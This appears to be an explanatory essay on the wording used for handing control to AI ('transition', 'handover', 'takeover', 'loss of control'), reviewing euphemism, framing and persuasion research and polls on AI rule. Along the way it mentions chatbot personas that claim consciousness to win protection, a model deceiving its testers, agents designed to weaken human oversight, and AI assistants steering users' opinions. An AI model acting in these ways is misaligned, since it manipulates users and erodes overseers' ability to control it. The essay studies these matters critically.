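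Successionism is one way to relieve the strain, though Kulveit doesn't claim it is the usual one. More builders tell themselves that it is better for responsible people to develop AI first, that they have to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk isn't very high. These beliefs may be true, but they also let the people who hold them keep their jobs.

Kulveit adds that AI systems now pass such ideas on. Where nobody moderates them, the chatbot personas that people keep alive and spread are those that win attention and protection, often by claiming to be conscious or by forming an emotional bond with a user. These personas tend to promote grand stories about humans and AI evolving together. Companies instead push their products to seem harmless and content to serve. These commercial assistants seldom call for humanity's replacement, but Kulveit thinks they repeat gentler ideas,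 such as "partnership" with AI. If an assistant tidying up an engineer's memo changes "takeover" to "transition", the engineer may accept the word as neutral editing. Kulveit regards the overall effect as unclear and gives no measurements of it.

### What his readers objected to

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it. Kulveit accepts this, and he says at the start that he won't examine whether successionist claims are true. But he also calls them "false and dangerous", and most of his direct arguments against them are in a short appendix. One reader replied that the essay doesn't address the main question of whether people or advanced AI systems would take better care of what is valuable.

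The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He added that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, because people who warn of catastrophe also get to be heroes and can feel they understand something momentous that others have missed. Another reader wondered whether near-certainty of doom was the comfortable belief for him, since further bad news would hardly hurt and nobody could blame him for failing. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about the ideas surrounding doom and had made notes on them. He conceded that several different examples would have been better than one.

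Other readers doubted that the discomfort exists. One suggested that Kulveit was attributing his own feelings to successionists, and that most of them have never seriously considered the downside and so have no fear to relieve. A reader sympathetic to successionism said he didn't work in AI and had no such temptation.

Kulveit supports his account with quotations from successionists, which show what they believe but not what they felt beforehand. If he is right, people should become more favourable to AI rule after they start building AI, and more so as the systems improve. To test this, researchers would have to question the same people before they joined AI companies, while they worked there and after they left. Finding more successionists inside the companies than outside wouldn't be enough, because people who already like the idea may be more likely to apply.

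### An engineer who says "transition"

Suppose an engineer trains models to do AI research. Over lunch she says that everyone will have more time for their children after "the transition". She could have said, "I am helping to build systems that may end up making decisions nobody can overrule, and most people haven't agreed to it."

On Bandura's account, she avoids the second sentence because it would make her think badly of herself. On Kulveit's account, she may never have felt guilty. She picked up "transition" from colleagues, who had kept using it because it made lunch more pleasant than "takeover" did. The two accounts are compatible, since a word can spread among anxious colleagues and then protect a newcomer's conscience.

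Or she may believe that AI systems will govern better than people do, and consider "transition" the plain term. Sincerity alone doesn't rule out moral disengagement. Moral justification, the first of Bandura's eight mechanisms, works because the person believes in the cause, as many soldiers who commit atrocities do. But Bandura's theory is about people who do harm. If AI rule would be good for everyone, including by giving people a fair chance to refuse it, the engineer has no wrongdoing to disengage from. A critic who infers moral disengagement from her word choice alone has assumed that AI rule would be harmful, which is the point they disagree about.

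A fairer question is whether the word keeps her from noticing something that would matter by her own standards. A friend could show her the longer sentence and ask what is wrong with it. If she corrects a factual error, or agrees that the sentence is accurate and supports the project as firmly as before, the soft word hid little from her. If she dislikes the sentence but can't find anything false in it, the word probably did hide something. Discomfort isn't proof, though, because a surgeon may also flinch at an accurate description of a good operation.

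An engineer's attitude to bad news is a better sign of whether her confidence is sincere. Bandura describes an American arms dealer named Terpil, who supplied despots with weapons and assassination equipment and called this meeting "consumer needs". When asked how his customers used the goods, he said, "I don't ever want to know that." An engineer who sincerely expects a good outcome should want to know if a model has deceived its testers, because deception would make that outcome less likely. If she finds reasons not to read the test report, her confidence serves some purpose other than predicting the outcome.

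Her friend could also ask what she would call the same event if a rival company or a hostile government built the systems. Someone who believes that AI rule is good no matter who builds it should still say "transition". She might have a good reason to switch to "takeover", such as the rival testing its models less carefully, but she should be able to explain that reason.

These tests would miss someone like the AI builder Teslo met, who expects AI rule without wanting it, because he can say the plain sentence aloud. Bandura notes that people also excuse their conduct by treating it as forced on them by circumstances. Someone who believes AI rule will come whatever he does can describe it accurately and still continue his work.

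## How soft words wear out and are answered with hard ones

A mild word can lose its mildness when people who dislike the thing it refers to come to dislike the word as well. Opponents may also answer it with a harsher word. Both happened to the vocabulary of AI rule in the autumn of 2026.

### The euphemism treadmill

An American association concerned with intellectual disability once had the terms "idiotic and feebleminded" in its name. People considered these words compassionate at the time, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves*, but the words soon became playground taunts. The association had dropped them by 1933, and since 2007 it has been the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities.

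The psychologist Steven Pinker coined the name "euphemism treadmill" for the process in which a mild word takes on the bad associations of the thing it names and speakers have to replace it. In *The Game of the Name*, a New York Times article, Pinker (1994) gives the example of "water closet", which gave way to "toilet", "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory" in turn. He concludes that "concepts, not words, are in charge". People's feelings about a thing spread to its new name, and the new name doesn't change them. Sharon Henderson Taylor had described a "euphemism cycle" twenty years earlier, as Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* notes.

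Speakers can also return to a word they abandoned. Pinker mentions that "slum" gave way to "ghetto" and then to "inner city", after which the Los Angeles Times reported that the term was "slum" again.

The linguist John McWhorter, quoted in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, considers the process inevitable and healthy. People can replace a word faster than they can change opinions, so the old opinions eventually attach to each new term. On this view, someone who adopts a new term may just be trying to be polite for a few more years.

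If Pinker is right, a public that dislikes AI rule will come to dislike "handover", then "stewardship", then whatever word follows. Each new word would win approval only for a while, but that may be long enough when the decision is permanent. A disability charity that picks a bad name can change it later, whereas voters who approved "stewardship" while the word still sounded pleasant might have no way to withdraw their approval.

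### Familiar phrases that nobody notices

Pinker's explanation implies that a euphemism should become less polite the longer people use it, because it absorbs more bad associations. In 2006 the communication researchers McGlone, Beck and Pfiester compared this idea with a nearly opposite one, that a familiar euphemism may work as camouflage because listeners have heard it so often that they process it without thinking about what it refers to.

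Their first study measured how polite and how familiar people found various euphemisms. In the second, participants read a story that described a trip to the toilet with the literal "urinate", the familiar "use the bathroom" or the rarer "heed Nature's call". They later wrote down every event they could remember. Of those who had read "urinate", 87% mentioned the trip, so embarrassment probably didn't stop people from reporting it. Overall, the results contradicted the idea that familiar euphemisms are contaminated and fitted the idea that they are camouflaged.

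This is a problem for the treadmill as a general law, but it doesn't rule out the disability example. Speakers drop euphemisms that have taken on unpleasant associations, so a study of current phrases will mostly find ones that never did. The subject also matters. Most people are mildly embarrassed by urination but feel no contempt for those who do it, whereas many people did feel contempt for those described as "feebleminded", and children could use the word to wound. McGlone and his colleagues themselves objected to treating ethnic terms as euphemisms of the same kind as "use the bathroom".

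The same euphemism for ceding control to AI might come to mean different things to different people. An engineer who hears "transition" every day may stop noticing that it refers to anything in particular, while her neighbour, who reads it in news reports about losing her job and her vote, may start to hear it as a threat.

### From "handover" to "handoverism"

The fastest apparent case of the euphemism treadmill in this field took about six weeks. Critics have used the label "handoverism" more than anyone else, but at least one early user was sympathetic to the idea. Parekh credits Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay with the clearest definition. Handoverists in Alexander's sense, unlike successionists, still put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds this view plausible.

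Bill Gurley wrote on November 16 that it was "critically important" for everyone thinking about AI to know the term, and his post had 136,000 views when Parekh copied it. On December 3 Mowshowitz titled that week's newsletter "Beware the Handover", and the next day he wrote that most AI companies and their leaders know handoverism is "deeply unwanted". By then Jan Leike and Dario Amodei had publicly rejected handoverism.

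This resembles the euphemism treadmill but differs in two ways. People attach the bad associations mainly to a new word with a hostile-sounding suffix, and still use "handover" for hospital shifts and house keys. A treadmill also requires a milder replacement, and no such term has yet replaced either word.

The label may also have had little to do with the hostility. Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public, so people may have already disliked the idea and only needed a name for it. That would support Pinker's claim that people's attitudes follow the concept rather than the word, but it would mean that the word itself hardly changed.

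A single case shows that a label can turn negative this fast, but not how fast labels usually do, particularly since people noticed this one because it turned. A fairer test would take a list of terms from AI companies' documents in, say, 2023, and ask members of the public every year how pleasant each one sounds.

### When listeners hear both sides

In most experiments on euphemism, each participant reads one description, but voters usually hear several. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combines the results of 138 experiments on political framing. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and a negligible effect on behaviour. The effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where participants were given competing frames. Amsalem and Zoizner infer that politicians and other elites have a limited ability to steer citizens by framing, and that citizens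 are more competent than some scholars think.

This suggests that calling the transfer of control to AI a "handover" will influence people less once others have called it a "surrender", but only if the same people hear both words. Newspaper readers had probably seen both by December 2026, but an employee whose colleagues all say "transition" might not hear a harsher word for it.

Two slanted words can also cancel each other out without informing anybody. A voter who hears "stewardship" from a minister and "surrender" from the opposition may end up with the opinion she started with, and she still won't know whether parliament could remove the system.

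### The beast and the virus

Much of the vocabulary for ceding control is metaphorical, so it matters how strongly a metaphor can affect judgment. In the best-known study, *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), people read a short report about crime in Addison, an imaginary American city. The report called crime either a "beast" or a "virus" and was otherwise the same. Readers of the "beast" version favored enforcement, such as more police patrols, more than readers of the "virus" version, who leaned more toward social reform. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 follow-up by the same researchers, found the same pattern when participants chose from a list of policies.

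Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the report contained other metaphors, such as weakened "defense systems" and a city that had "succumbed" to crime. They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, with 1,790 participants after exclusions, and added a version that called crime a "problem" and versions without the supporting metaphors. They scored each participant by the number of enforcement policies among their top two choices.

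The metaphors made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In the last one, which was large enough to detect a small effect, the average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". In the two experiments that also asked people for their preferences beforehand, people moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whatever the wording. That comparison is imperfect, because the earlier question was about the country's main cities and the later one was about a single city with rapidly rising crime.

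In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that the meaning of one of the answers had changed. On a scale from reform to pure enforcement, which scored 100, people rated neighbourhood watch programmes at 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that answer, pooled part of the data from Steen's fourth experiment with a new experiment of their own, and found the effect they had predicted. They then ran another experiment with only patrols and school reform as the possible answers.

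| Data | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 experiments | 939 | 42% | 31% |
| Pooled data, neighbourhood watch counted as reform | 876 | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| Patrols or school reform only | 521 | 61.0% | 53.4% |

The pooled result is fragile, because the same data showed a significant effect in the opposite direction when neighbourhood watch was still counted as enforcement. Readers of "beast" were also somewhat more likely than readers of "virus" to choose welfare and jobs, which the theory doesn't predict. The experiment with two options is better evidence because its result doesn't depend on classifying an ambiguous answer, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* repeated the original study, and the main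 effect held up, according to *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

The effect is probably real, but it is small and hard to detect. In the experiment with two options, the wording changed the answers by about 8 percentage points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. About a third of the participants could not remember which metaphor they had read, but it influenced them about as much as everybody else. A listener may therefore not know whether "handover" has affected her opinion of AI rule, but she would be wrong to assume that one metaphor accounts for most of it.

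### Four hard words

Opponents of AI rule have answered these euphemisms with words that are at least as loaded. The five questions apply to those words too.

| Question | "Surrendering free will" | "Takeover" | "AI god" | "Permanent disempowerment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up control? | "Humans", as one losing side | Unstated | Unstated | Usually "humanity" |
| Who receives it? | AI, as the victor | Whoever does the taking | One all-powerful AI | Unstated |
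| Who agreed? | The losers, under pressure | Nobody | Unstated, though nobody elects a god | Unstated |
| Can anyone undo it? | Unstated | Unstated | No | No |
| What happens to people afterwards? | They can no longer choose anything | Unstated | It depends on the god's character | They have no real influence |

"Surrendering free will" is the least accurate of the four. Free will is the ability to choose, and people keep it under every kind of government. Even a prisoner can decide whether to read or sleep. AI systems could instead take away people's authority over laws, money and force. The exaggeration also lets people who favour a great deal of AI rule truthfully deny that they want to abolish free will. The Axios critics whom Mowshowitz quotes spoke of a slippery slope to "forfeiting" free will, which also suggests that people would lose it through some fault of their own.

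"Takeover" is the right word for an AI system seizing servers or weapons against everyone's wishes, but not for an arrangement that voters chose. Parekh makes this distinction when he writes that handoverists expect the change to come "gently, and by choice", unlike a takeover by Skynet, the military computer in the Terminator films. Some cases would be harder to label. If a company quietly gave its AI systems authority over a country's payments network, its managers could call it a handover, but the public, whom nobody had asked, could reasonably call it a takeover. The verb "take over" is also much milder than the noun, since nobody calls it a takeover when a night nurse takes over a ward.

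People on both sides say "god". Alexander gave the name "God" to the version of handover he seems to prefer, and Teslo uses "AI God" for the future she fears. The word is unusually clear about power and permanence. But it also suggests that the system never makes mistakes, which reassures people who want AI rule but which no engineer could promise. It also implies that a single system will rule, so it doesn't fit the future Parekh expects, in which billions of AI systems work for billions of people.

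"Permanent disempowerment" comes closest to a plain term because it describes a situation that people are in and can't change. Teslo used it for the outcome the AI builder she met was resigned to, and it seems to describe fairly what he expected. A supporter could still object to the prefix "dis-", because nobody can disempower a person who has no power. A farmer under a dictatorship, for example, has almost no influence over the direction of her society, and she might have more under a kind and attentive AI.

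Elon Musk still expects superintelligence to leave the human race "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios report quoted by Mowshowitz. The comparison is more informative than most of these words because it describes how people would live afterwards. A pet Labrador is well fed and sleeps indoors, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds.

### "Human control" and "just a tool"

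Opponents of handover use pleasant phrases as well as harsh ones. Amodei complained that unnamed rival executives talk about "human control and agency" and say that AI should be "just a tool" without substantially changing what their companies build. Castro reports Amodei as saying that every AI company is automating increasingly complex work while acknowledging the risks and adding safeguards, so what matters is where people draw the boundaries.

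One reply to Amodei's complaint is that some of his rivals have said where they would draw the lines. In September 2026 Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", and he argued for international oversight. OpenAI published its proposal on November 30, after Amodei's complaint, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps to it. OpenAI will have shown that "human control" had practical meaning if it one day holds back a profitable model because it can't demonstrate the required safeguards.

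The charge also applies to Amodei, who made it. His phrase "legitimate democratic processes" doesn't specify which processes or what they could stop. Mowshowitz accuses AI companies in general of "mumbling applause light terms", which are phrases that win approval without committing the speaker to anything. He says they talk about doing something democratic and hope somebody will work out the details.

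Looking at the products is a better way to judge the phrases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers design AI agents in ways that make human oversight harder. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to "audit", "review" and "double-check" what an agent does, but users have almost no way to do so effectively. Long use of automated systems also weakens the critical thinking that oversight requires. A hospital could truthfully say that a doctor approves every decision an agent makes, even if the doctor sees only a summary and has partly forgotten how to make the decision herself.

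That supports Amodei's suspicion about the words, though it applies to the industry as a whole and doesn't show that anyone is insincere. Mitchell and colleagues think developers could fix much of the problem by giving the needs of human overseers as much weight as the agent's abilities. A company that did this could justifiably use the phrase "human control".

### "Alignment" and "safety"

Some defenders of AI interests similarly charge that "alignment" and "safety", the central terms of AI safety research, are mild names for domination. Schwitzgebel puts both "safe" and "aligned" in quotation marks in the title of his essay on AI persons, and *Safety without alignment* describes the usual approach as similar to slavery.

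The charge is partly fair as a description of the words. Two people who align their plans may each give way a little, but when a developer aligns a model, only the model changes. "Safety" doesn't specify who benefits, and in this field the beneficiaries are nearly always people. A procedure that erased a model's objections to its work could count as a safety improvement even if the model suffered from it. Both terms are also so familiar to researchers that they may hide what they describe, as "use the bathroom" does.

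The usual reply, as with "cage", is that "domination" is the misleading word if today's models have no interests. Even someone who thinks models may have interests can consider "safety" accurate for a measure that stops models from helping with a nerve agent. "Safety" leaves out what the model might lose, just as "road safety" leaves out what people who enjoy driving fast lose.

This argument depends on whether AI systems can be wronged, which definitions can't settle. Both sides could still accept more specific wording, such as "trained to follow the company's instructions, including an instruction to stop", which describes the relationship without calling it harmony or servitude. It also makes clear that the instructions come from a company, which matters to people who don't care about the interests of AI systems but don't want to be governed by a company.

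### One proposal in two sentences

An invented proposal shows how far fair wording can go. A government wants an AI system to set the national budget from 2030, and the company that built the system would run it. Parliament could not change the system's decisions. It could end the arrangement by a two-thirds vote, but only after ten years. The government intends to hold a referendum first. A minister and an opponent each sum this up in one sentence:

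- **Soft:** "The nation is moving to a trusted AI partnership in its public finances."
- **Hard:** "Politicians are surrendering the public purse to a machine god."

Neither the soft sentence nor the hard one mentions the company. In the soft sentence, "moving" hides who makes the decision, and "trusted" assumes the result of the referendum. "Partnership" is false for the first ten years, because a partner can refuse and parliament couldn't. In the hard sentence, "surrendering" is premature because voters might choose the arrangement freely, and a system that sets a budget and can lose the job after ten years isn't a god.

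When an editor replaces each loaded word with the fact it stands for, both sentences turn into the same description:

"If voters approve, an AI system will set taxes and public spending from 2030, and the company that built the system will run it. Parliament will not be able to change the system's decisions. After ten years, parliament can end the arrangement by a two-thirds vote."

The minister may want to add that governments could no longer borrow recklessly before elections, and the opponent that two general elections could pass without any party being able to change a tax. Each can do so in a separate sentence, which listeners will recognise as an argument and can dispute. The editor can check the description itself by asking both of them whether it contains anything false or omits a fact that might change a voter's mind.

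The description isn't perfectly neutral. It begins with the voters' approval, which will please the minister, while beginning with the ten years would please the opponent. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a similar difficulty finding a plain counterpart to "beast" and "virus", because replacing the metaphor with "problem" or "horrific problem" also changed how vivid and serious the crime seemed. The description is also much longer than either slogan. A headline writer could shorten it to "AI would set national budget for at least ten years", which leaves out the company and the referendum but makes clear who decides.

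### "Loss of control"

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about thirty governments, uses the official term "loss of control". The January 2025 edition applies it to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That definition is clear about whether people can undo the change.

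The phrase "loss of control" is less clear than its definition. It suggests that nobody chose what happened, as when a driver loses control of a car. A woman who gives her house to her son hasn't lost it. The report covers both a passive form, in which people gradually stop supervising systems they have come to rely on, and an active form, in which the systems undermine supervision. But a person who knew only the phrase might not think of a decision that voters approved in a referendum.

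The word "anyone's" in the definition also excludes much of the budget proposal. If the company can still change the system's instructions, the system is under somebody's control, so there has been no loss of control in the report's sense, even though Parliament has lost control of the budget for ten years. "Loss of control" is therefore a poor term for an arrangement that moves power from the public to a company, though it suits the danger the report had in mind.

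### Facts that wording can't settle

Even in the fair version of the budget proposal, the two sides might read "Parliament can end the arrangement" differently. The statement is legally true, but by 2040 most of the officials who knew how to write a budget would have retired, and the economy might have adapted to the system's decisions. The minister might expect a new team to learn the work within a year, while the opponent might expect the attempt to cause a financial crisis that no parliament would risk. If the opponent is right, the arrangement is permanent in practice.

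No adjective is neutral between those forecasts. "Reversible" assumes the minister is right, "irreversible" assumes the opponent is, and "potentially reversible" sounds fair but gives no indication of how likely reversal is. The statement that "the company will run" the system has the same problem. The company has received control of the budget only if its engineers can understand and correct what the system does. Otherwise, control has gone to the system and the statement is wrong.

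A reporter can still write accurately about such points by separating the law from the forecasts. She can write that parliament will have the legal power to end the arrangement, and that ministers expect it to be able to use that power but opponents do not. Readers can then ask the ministers, "Who would write the next budget if the system stopped?"

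## Whether wording makes people readier to cede control to AI

No published experiment seems to have described the same transfer of power to AI in soft, plain and hard words and compared how many people would accept it. Such an experiment would directly test whether wording makes people readier to cede control. Studies of whether an AI system's name changes how far people trust it come close, as do polls on which decisions people would leave to AI. The experiments on bribery, sewage sludge and assisted dying show what wording can do, but they are less relevant because they don't involve AI.

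### One system under six names

Journalists, officials and researchers call the same decision-making software an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether the choice of term matters.

In Langer and colleagues' first experiment, 397 people, mostly British, each rated one of ten terms with no further description. Participants rated a "computer program" as more controllable by humans (3.91 out of 5) than "artificial intelligence" (3.52). But the term did not significantly affect their judgments of whether the system would do 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather, better or worse than a person. The researchers suggest that the comparison with a person made participants think of every system simply as not human.

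In the second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system told him which factory machinery to check. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer calls. A comparison group read about a human manager, and everyone else read that the decision was made "autonomously without human intervention". The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

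| Who or what decided | Trust, evaluating Chris | Trust, assigning his work | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Fairness, assigning his work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 5.62 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 5.56 |
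| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 5.96 |

When the system evaluated Chris, people trusted it 1.19 points more if it was called a "sophisticated statistical model" than if it was called "artificial intelligence". That is a large difference, about as big as the usual spread of answers within a group. It is probably an overestimate, because each group had only 40 to 48 people and this was the largest of many differences. When the system assigned maintenance work, however, "statistical model" was the least trusted name, so a name that increases trust in one task may not do so in another.

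The system's task affected people's trust more than its name did. People trusted "artificial intelligence" about twice as much to assign Chris's work as to evaluate him, and whatever the system was called, they trusted its evaluations less than the manager's. The names may also have conveyed different facts about the system. A "statistical model" sounds like a formula that somebody at the company could inspect, while "artificial intelligence" may suggest something with a will of its own. Chris's employer could presumably stop using the system next week, so even under the most trusted name, people approved only a reversible arrangement.

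### Several pages to read

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of news articles about either recommendation systems or the language models behind chatbots. Half the readers received versions that described the systems in human terms. For example, one article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

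The 815 participants who passed a reading test answered questions before and afterwards. Some questions were about loss of control. For example, participants rated how much they agreed that humans might be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. Other questions were about responsibility for harm, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike the usual significance test, Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When the two technologies were combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive, so humanlike wording may have had a modest effect that the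 study was too small to detect.

Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing, but even these articles produced no clear change in their views on loss of control. The questions on that topic differed before and after the reading and came in a fixed order, so any change is hard to interpret. This doesn't affect the comparison between humanlike and plain wording in the same way, because both groups answered the same questions.

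The two studies are compatible if a word matters most to people who know little else. Langer's participants had only a name and a few sentences, while Hou's had several pages of facts. Factual details also weakened the effect of euphemism in Walker's experiments. If this explanation is right, "AI stewardship" would influence readers more in a headline or a poll question than in a long article that explained who could dismiss the steward.

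Public ideas about AI may also be easier to change than ideas about older subjects. Participants in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, called AI systems "assistants", "proto-entities" and an "invisible friend". Drawing on earlier research on social movements, the study argues that a frame is more open to challenge while people disagree about it. This is a reason to expect new words to have some influence, but the study didn't measure how much.

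### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans oppose letting AI make important decisions alone, so a euphemism would have to change many people's minds. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Roughly half wanted no AI in those decisions. More would accept AI as an assistant, for example 34% in hiring and 26% in parole decisions.

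Other pollsters asked about society as a whole. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll of voters on superintelligence. The closest question to one about AI replacing humanity comes from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), which asked about threats to human survival. That question measures worry, so it can't identify the few people who might welcome a successor.

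| Reported by | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teslo | Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| Teslo | An AI-run future | 67% view it negatively |
| Teslo | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Teslo | Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| Teslo | Having no superintelligent AI agents at all | 45% want this |
| Mousicos | Companies building superintelligent AI | More than half oppose it |
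| Quinnipiac University Poll | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 73% are very or somewhat concerned |

The table describes the Blue Rose questions as Teslo summarized them, and small differences in the original wording could matter. Results for "an AI-run future" and "a world run by superintelligent AI" differ by eight points, though the phrases sound much the same. The word "superintelligent" may have made AI rule sound more competent, or the two questions may have had different answer options.

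Poll results on stopping AI seem to depend heavily on which answers are offered. Teslo reports that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Somebody who wants AI to slow down might push the button if the only alternative were to let it advance unchecked. Advocates could therefore give different impressions of what the public wants by accurately citing different polls.

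Survey questions can also contain an assumption. Two-thirds of adults told the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, that such AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. "Proper" safeguards presumably prevent significant harm, so the condition makes it hard to answer no. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes another Blue Rose survey, which asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. One question asked who should own the machines. To answer it, people had to accept such a world for the moment, although 65% of the people in Teslo's survey opposed a world without work.

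In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF accuses Blue Rose of slanting an earlier report by highlighting the 69% who expected superintelligent AI to be "mostly harmful" and burying an almost even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future. The report also tested a political advertisement that said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. The complaint about the advertisement is serious, because a false figure can affect people's answers however it is worded. But the two poll results are consistent, since people can be hopeful about AI and still fear superintelligence. ITIF's description of superintelligence as a "science-fiction hypothetical" is also loaded, since several companies openly say they are trying to build it.

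A study by Clearer Thinking includes a plainer item, "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", in its list of worries about AI. The example given is that humans no longer make major decisions affecting millions of people. Respondents can see from this what is at stake, but not whether people could take the decisions back.

Party loyalty may matter more than any of these word choices. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, Rutgers found that confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence was still 46%. One possible reason is that the presidency had changed hands. A wording effect of a few points would be hard to notice beside swings of that size.

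### When AI supplies the words

People increasingly ask AI systems to explain political questions and draft their messages, so an AI system can choose the words people use to think about AI rule. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested something similar in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those with the assistant were more likely to take its side in the post, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

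The assistant suggested opinions as well as words, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the assistant only replaced "takeover" with "transition". The result does suggest that people can absorb a view from text they believe they are writing themselves.

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than a short written message from the same model. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Where the researchers checked a month later, between a third and a half of the change remained.

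Persuasion can last longer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. In both studies, the AI gave people reasons and evidence, so an AI trying to make AI rule popular would probably gain more by choosing which facts to mention than by choosing a gentle name for it. Newer models may also persuade better than the ones in these experiments.

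### From a word to a policy

A soft word has to get through five steps before it can change what a country does:

1. **Exposure.** People have to encounter the word. Engineers who discuss "the transition" over lunch have no effect on a voter who never hears it.
2. **Changed judgment.** The word has to make some of those people more favourable. Langer's results and the general experiments on euphemism suggest that it can, while Hou's suggest that the change may be very small.
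3. **Lasting change.** The new judgment has to survive time and argument. Experiments on wording usually question people minutes after they read the text, and framing has less effect when people also hear the other side.
4. **Action.** People have to vote, campaign or buy differently. This is a weak point, since framing experiments on average find a negligible effect on behaviour.
5. **Effect on policy.** Governments or companies have to respond. No experiment on the wording of AI has tested this.

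An invented example shows how quickly an effect can shrink. Suppose that calling a proposal "AI stewardship" raises support by 6 percentage points among people who hear the phrase. It reaches 30% of the public, and half of the shift survives counterargument. Support among the whole public then rises by

6 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points.

In a country with 100 million voters, that is 900,000 people. In a referendum where everyone voted, the phrase could raise support from 49.5% to a majority, but not from 40%. The calculation covers only the first three steps, so the effect would be smaller if some of the people who changed their minds didn't vote, and larger if they persuaded their friends. An opposing slogan such as "machine god" could cancel it.

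The numbers are arbitrary, and more generous ones would give a larger effect. If the phrase reached 90% of people, raised their support by 12 points and met no opposition, public support would rise by 10.8 points. But the overall effect is the product of the steps, so a phrase that nobody hears or remembers has no effect, however persuasive it was in the laboratory.

### The few who build and govern AI

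The same 6-point shift could matter more inside an AI company or a ministry. Everyone there might hear "transition" every week with nobody arguing against the word, in which case the full shift would remain. Members can also act on their judgment directly, by approving a budget or removing a human check, without waiting for an election.

Suppose that nine directors vote on whether an AI system may approve its own successors. Each director decides independently and has a 50% chance of voting yes, so the proposal has a 50% chance of passing. If soft wording raises each director's chance to 56%, the proposal's chance rises to about 64%. The increase is this large because each director was about equally likely to vote either way. If each began with a 10% chance of voting yes, an extra 6 points would leave the proposal's chance below 1%. Real directors also talk to one another, which could spread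 the wording's effect or lead someone to point out the euphemism.

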